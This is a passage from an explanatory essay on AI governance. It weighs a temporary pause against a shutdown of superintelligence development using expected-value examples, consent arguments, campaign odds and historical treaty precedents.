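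The rule also leaves out what people might learn by waiting. Unlike extinction, a halt can be reversed. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, for an average of 50%, and a halt would show which is right but reduce the value of either outcome by 5%. Governments could then go ahead if the risk is 10% and stay stopped if it is 90%. If a world without superintelligence is worth 0.3, waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.57, compared with 0.50 for going ahead immediately. Irving doubts that people will settle the main disagreements before it is too late to change course. If he is right, governments would gain little from waiting to learn the risk, and the case for a halt depends mostly on making AI safer in the meantime.

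Precaution is a different way to handle ignorance. Ralston wants clear evidence that self-improving AI is safe before anyone builds it, which puts the burden of proof on developers and doesn't require an estimate of p₀. But if a halt could itself cause serious harm, such as permanent tyranny, a precautionary government would have to ask for evidence about that too. Precaution therefore helps more in choosing a short, reversible pause than in choosing a shutdown.

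Consent is harder to express in the formula. If p₀ is 1%, p₁ is zero and d is 2%, going ahead scores higher under the rule, by 0.99 to 0.98. Barnes would presumably still object. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026), she thinks the world would agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner is not worth "whole number percentage risks" of destroying civilisation. With just over eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to more than 80 million expected deaths. Véliz compares technology executives to the bankers of 2008, because other people bear most of the risk of their decisions.

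No policy on AI could get the consent of all eight billion people, and people dying of diseases that AI might cure have not consented to a halt either. Elected governments are probably the best available substitute for universal consent, although they too would be deciding for foreigners and people not yet born. The lack of consent is therefore a strong objection to letting a few companies decide, but it is less useful for working out what governments should choose.

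### What is enough, and what is worth asking for?

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction and that only a worldwide prohibition can prevent it. The first claim is stronger than the second. Even if only a ban would be enough, a slowdown could still lower the risk by a few percentage points, as the short pause does in the invented example.

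Whether to campaign for a measure also depends on its chance of adoption. In the example with a 50% risk, the pause adds about 0.02 to the expected value and the shutdown adds 0.22, or 11 times as much. A campaign with a 20% chance of winning the pause would be worth 0.0039. A campaign for the shutdown would be worth slightly more, 0.0044, if it had a 2% chance of winning, but 0.0022 if it had a 1% chance. Supporters of the two measures might therefore agree about the danger and how much each measure would help, but disagree about how likely each is to be adopted.

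Irving is fairly hopeful about the politics. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says a slowdown might need the agreement of fewer than ten people, mainly the heads of the laboratories and the leaders of a few countries. But any of them could refuse, and he says the heads of the laboratories do not want to hear about slowing down unilaterally.

A modest measure is worth more if it leads to a stronger one. In the example, the pause campaign would be worth more than the campaign with a 2% chance of winning a shutdown if a pause had more than about a one-in-80 chance of leading to a shutdown later. Christiano makes a practical argument of this kind, that developers should probably slow down now until they have the security and risk management to brake when it matters most.

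Limited treaties have only sometimes led to stronger ones. The 1985 ozone treaty set no binding limits, but a second treaty did in 1987, though the ozone hole and affordable substitutes may have contributed more to that change than the first treaty. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground. Public alarm about fallout subsided, and the two superpowers kept testing underground for more than 25 years. Countries adopted a complete ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect.

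Experiments on individuals have had equally mixed results. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californians to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Only 17% of those asked outright agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign. But in 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that people were more likely to grant a modest favour if they had just refused a huge one. By analogy, campaigners could ask for a pause first to make a shutdown easier to win, or ask for a shutdown first to make a pause look reasonable. Both experiments studied individuals, however, so they offer little evidence about treaties between governments.

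The record on whether AI pauses lead to stronger measures is short and mixed. Campaigners' demands have grown from the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter to a bill that includes a permanent ban. But no government has adopted even the six-month pause, so nobody has tested whether a compulsory pause would lead to a shutdown. Anthropic's pledge to pause did not lead to a stronger one, and the company dropped it.

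Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. People who call for a pause could also lose credibility if governments ignore them and no catastrophe follows. A pause is more likely to lead to stronger measures if its supporters say in advance what it is for, and if it leaves behind things a longer halt would need, such as inspectors or chip registers.
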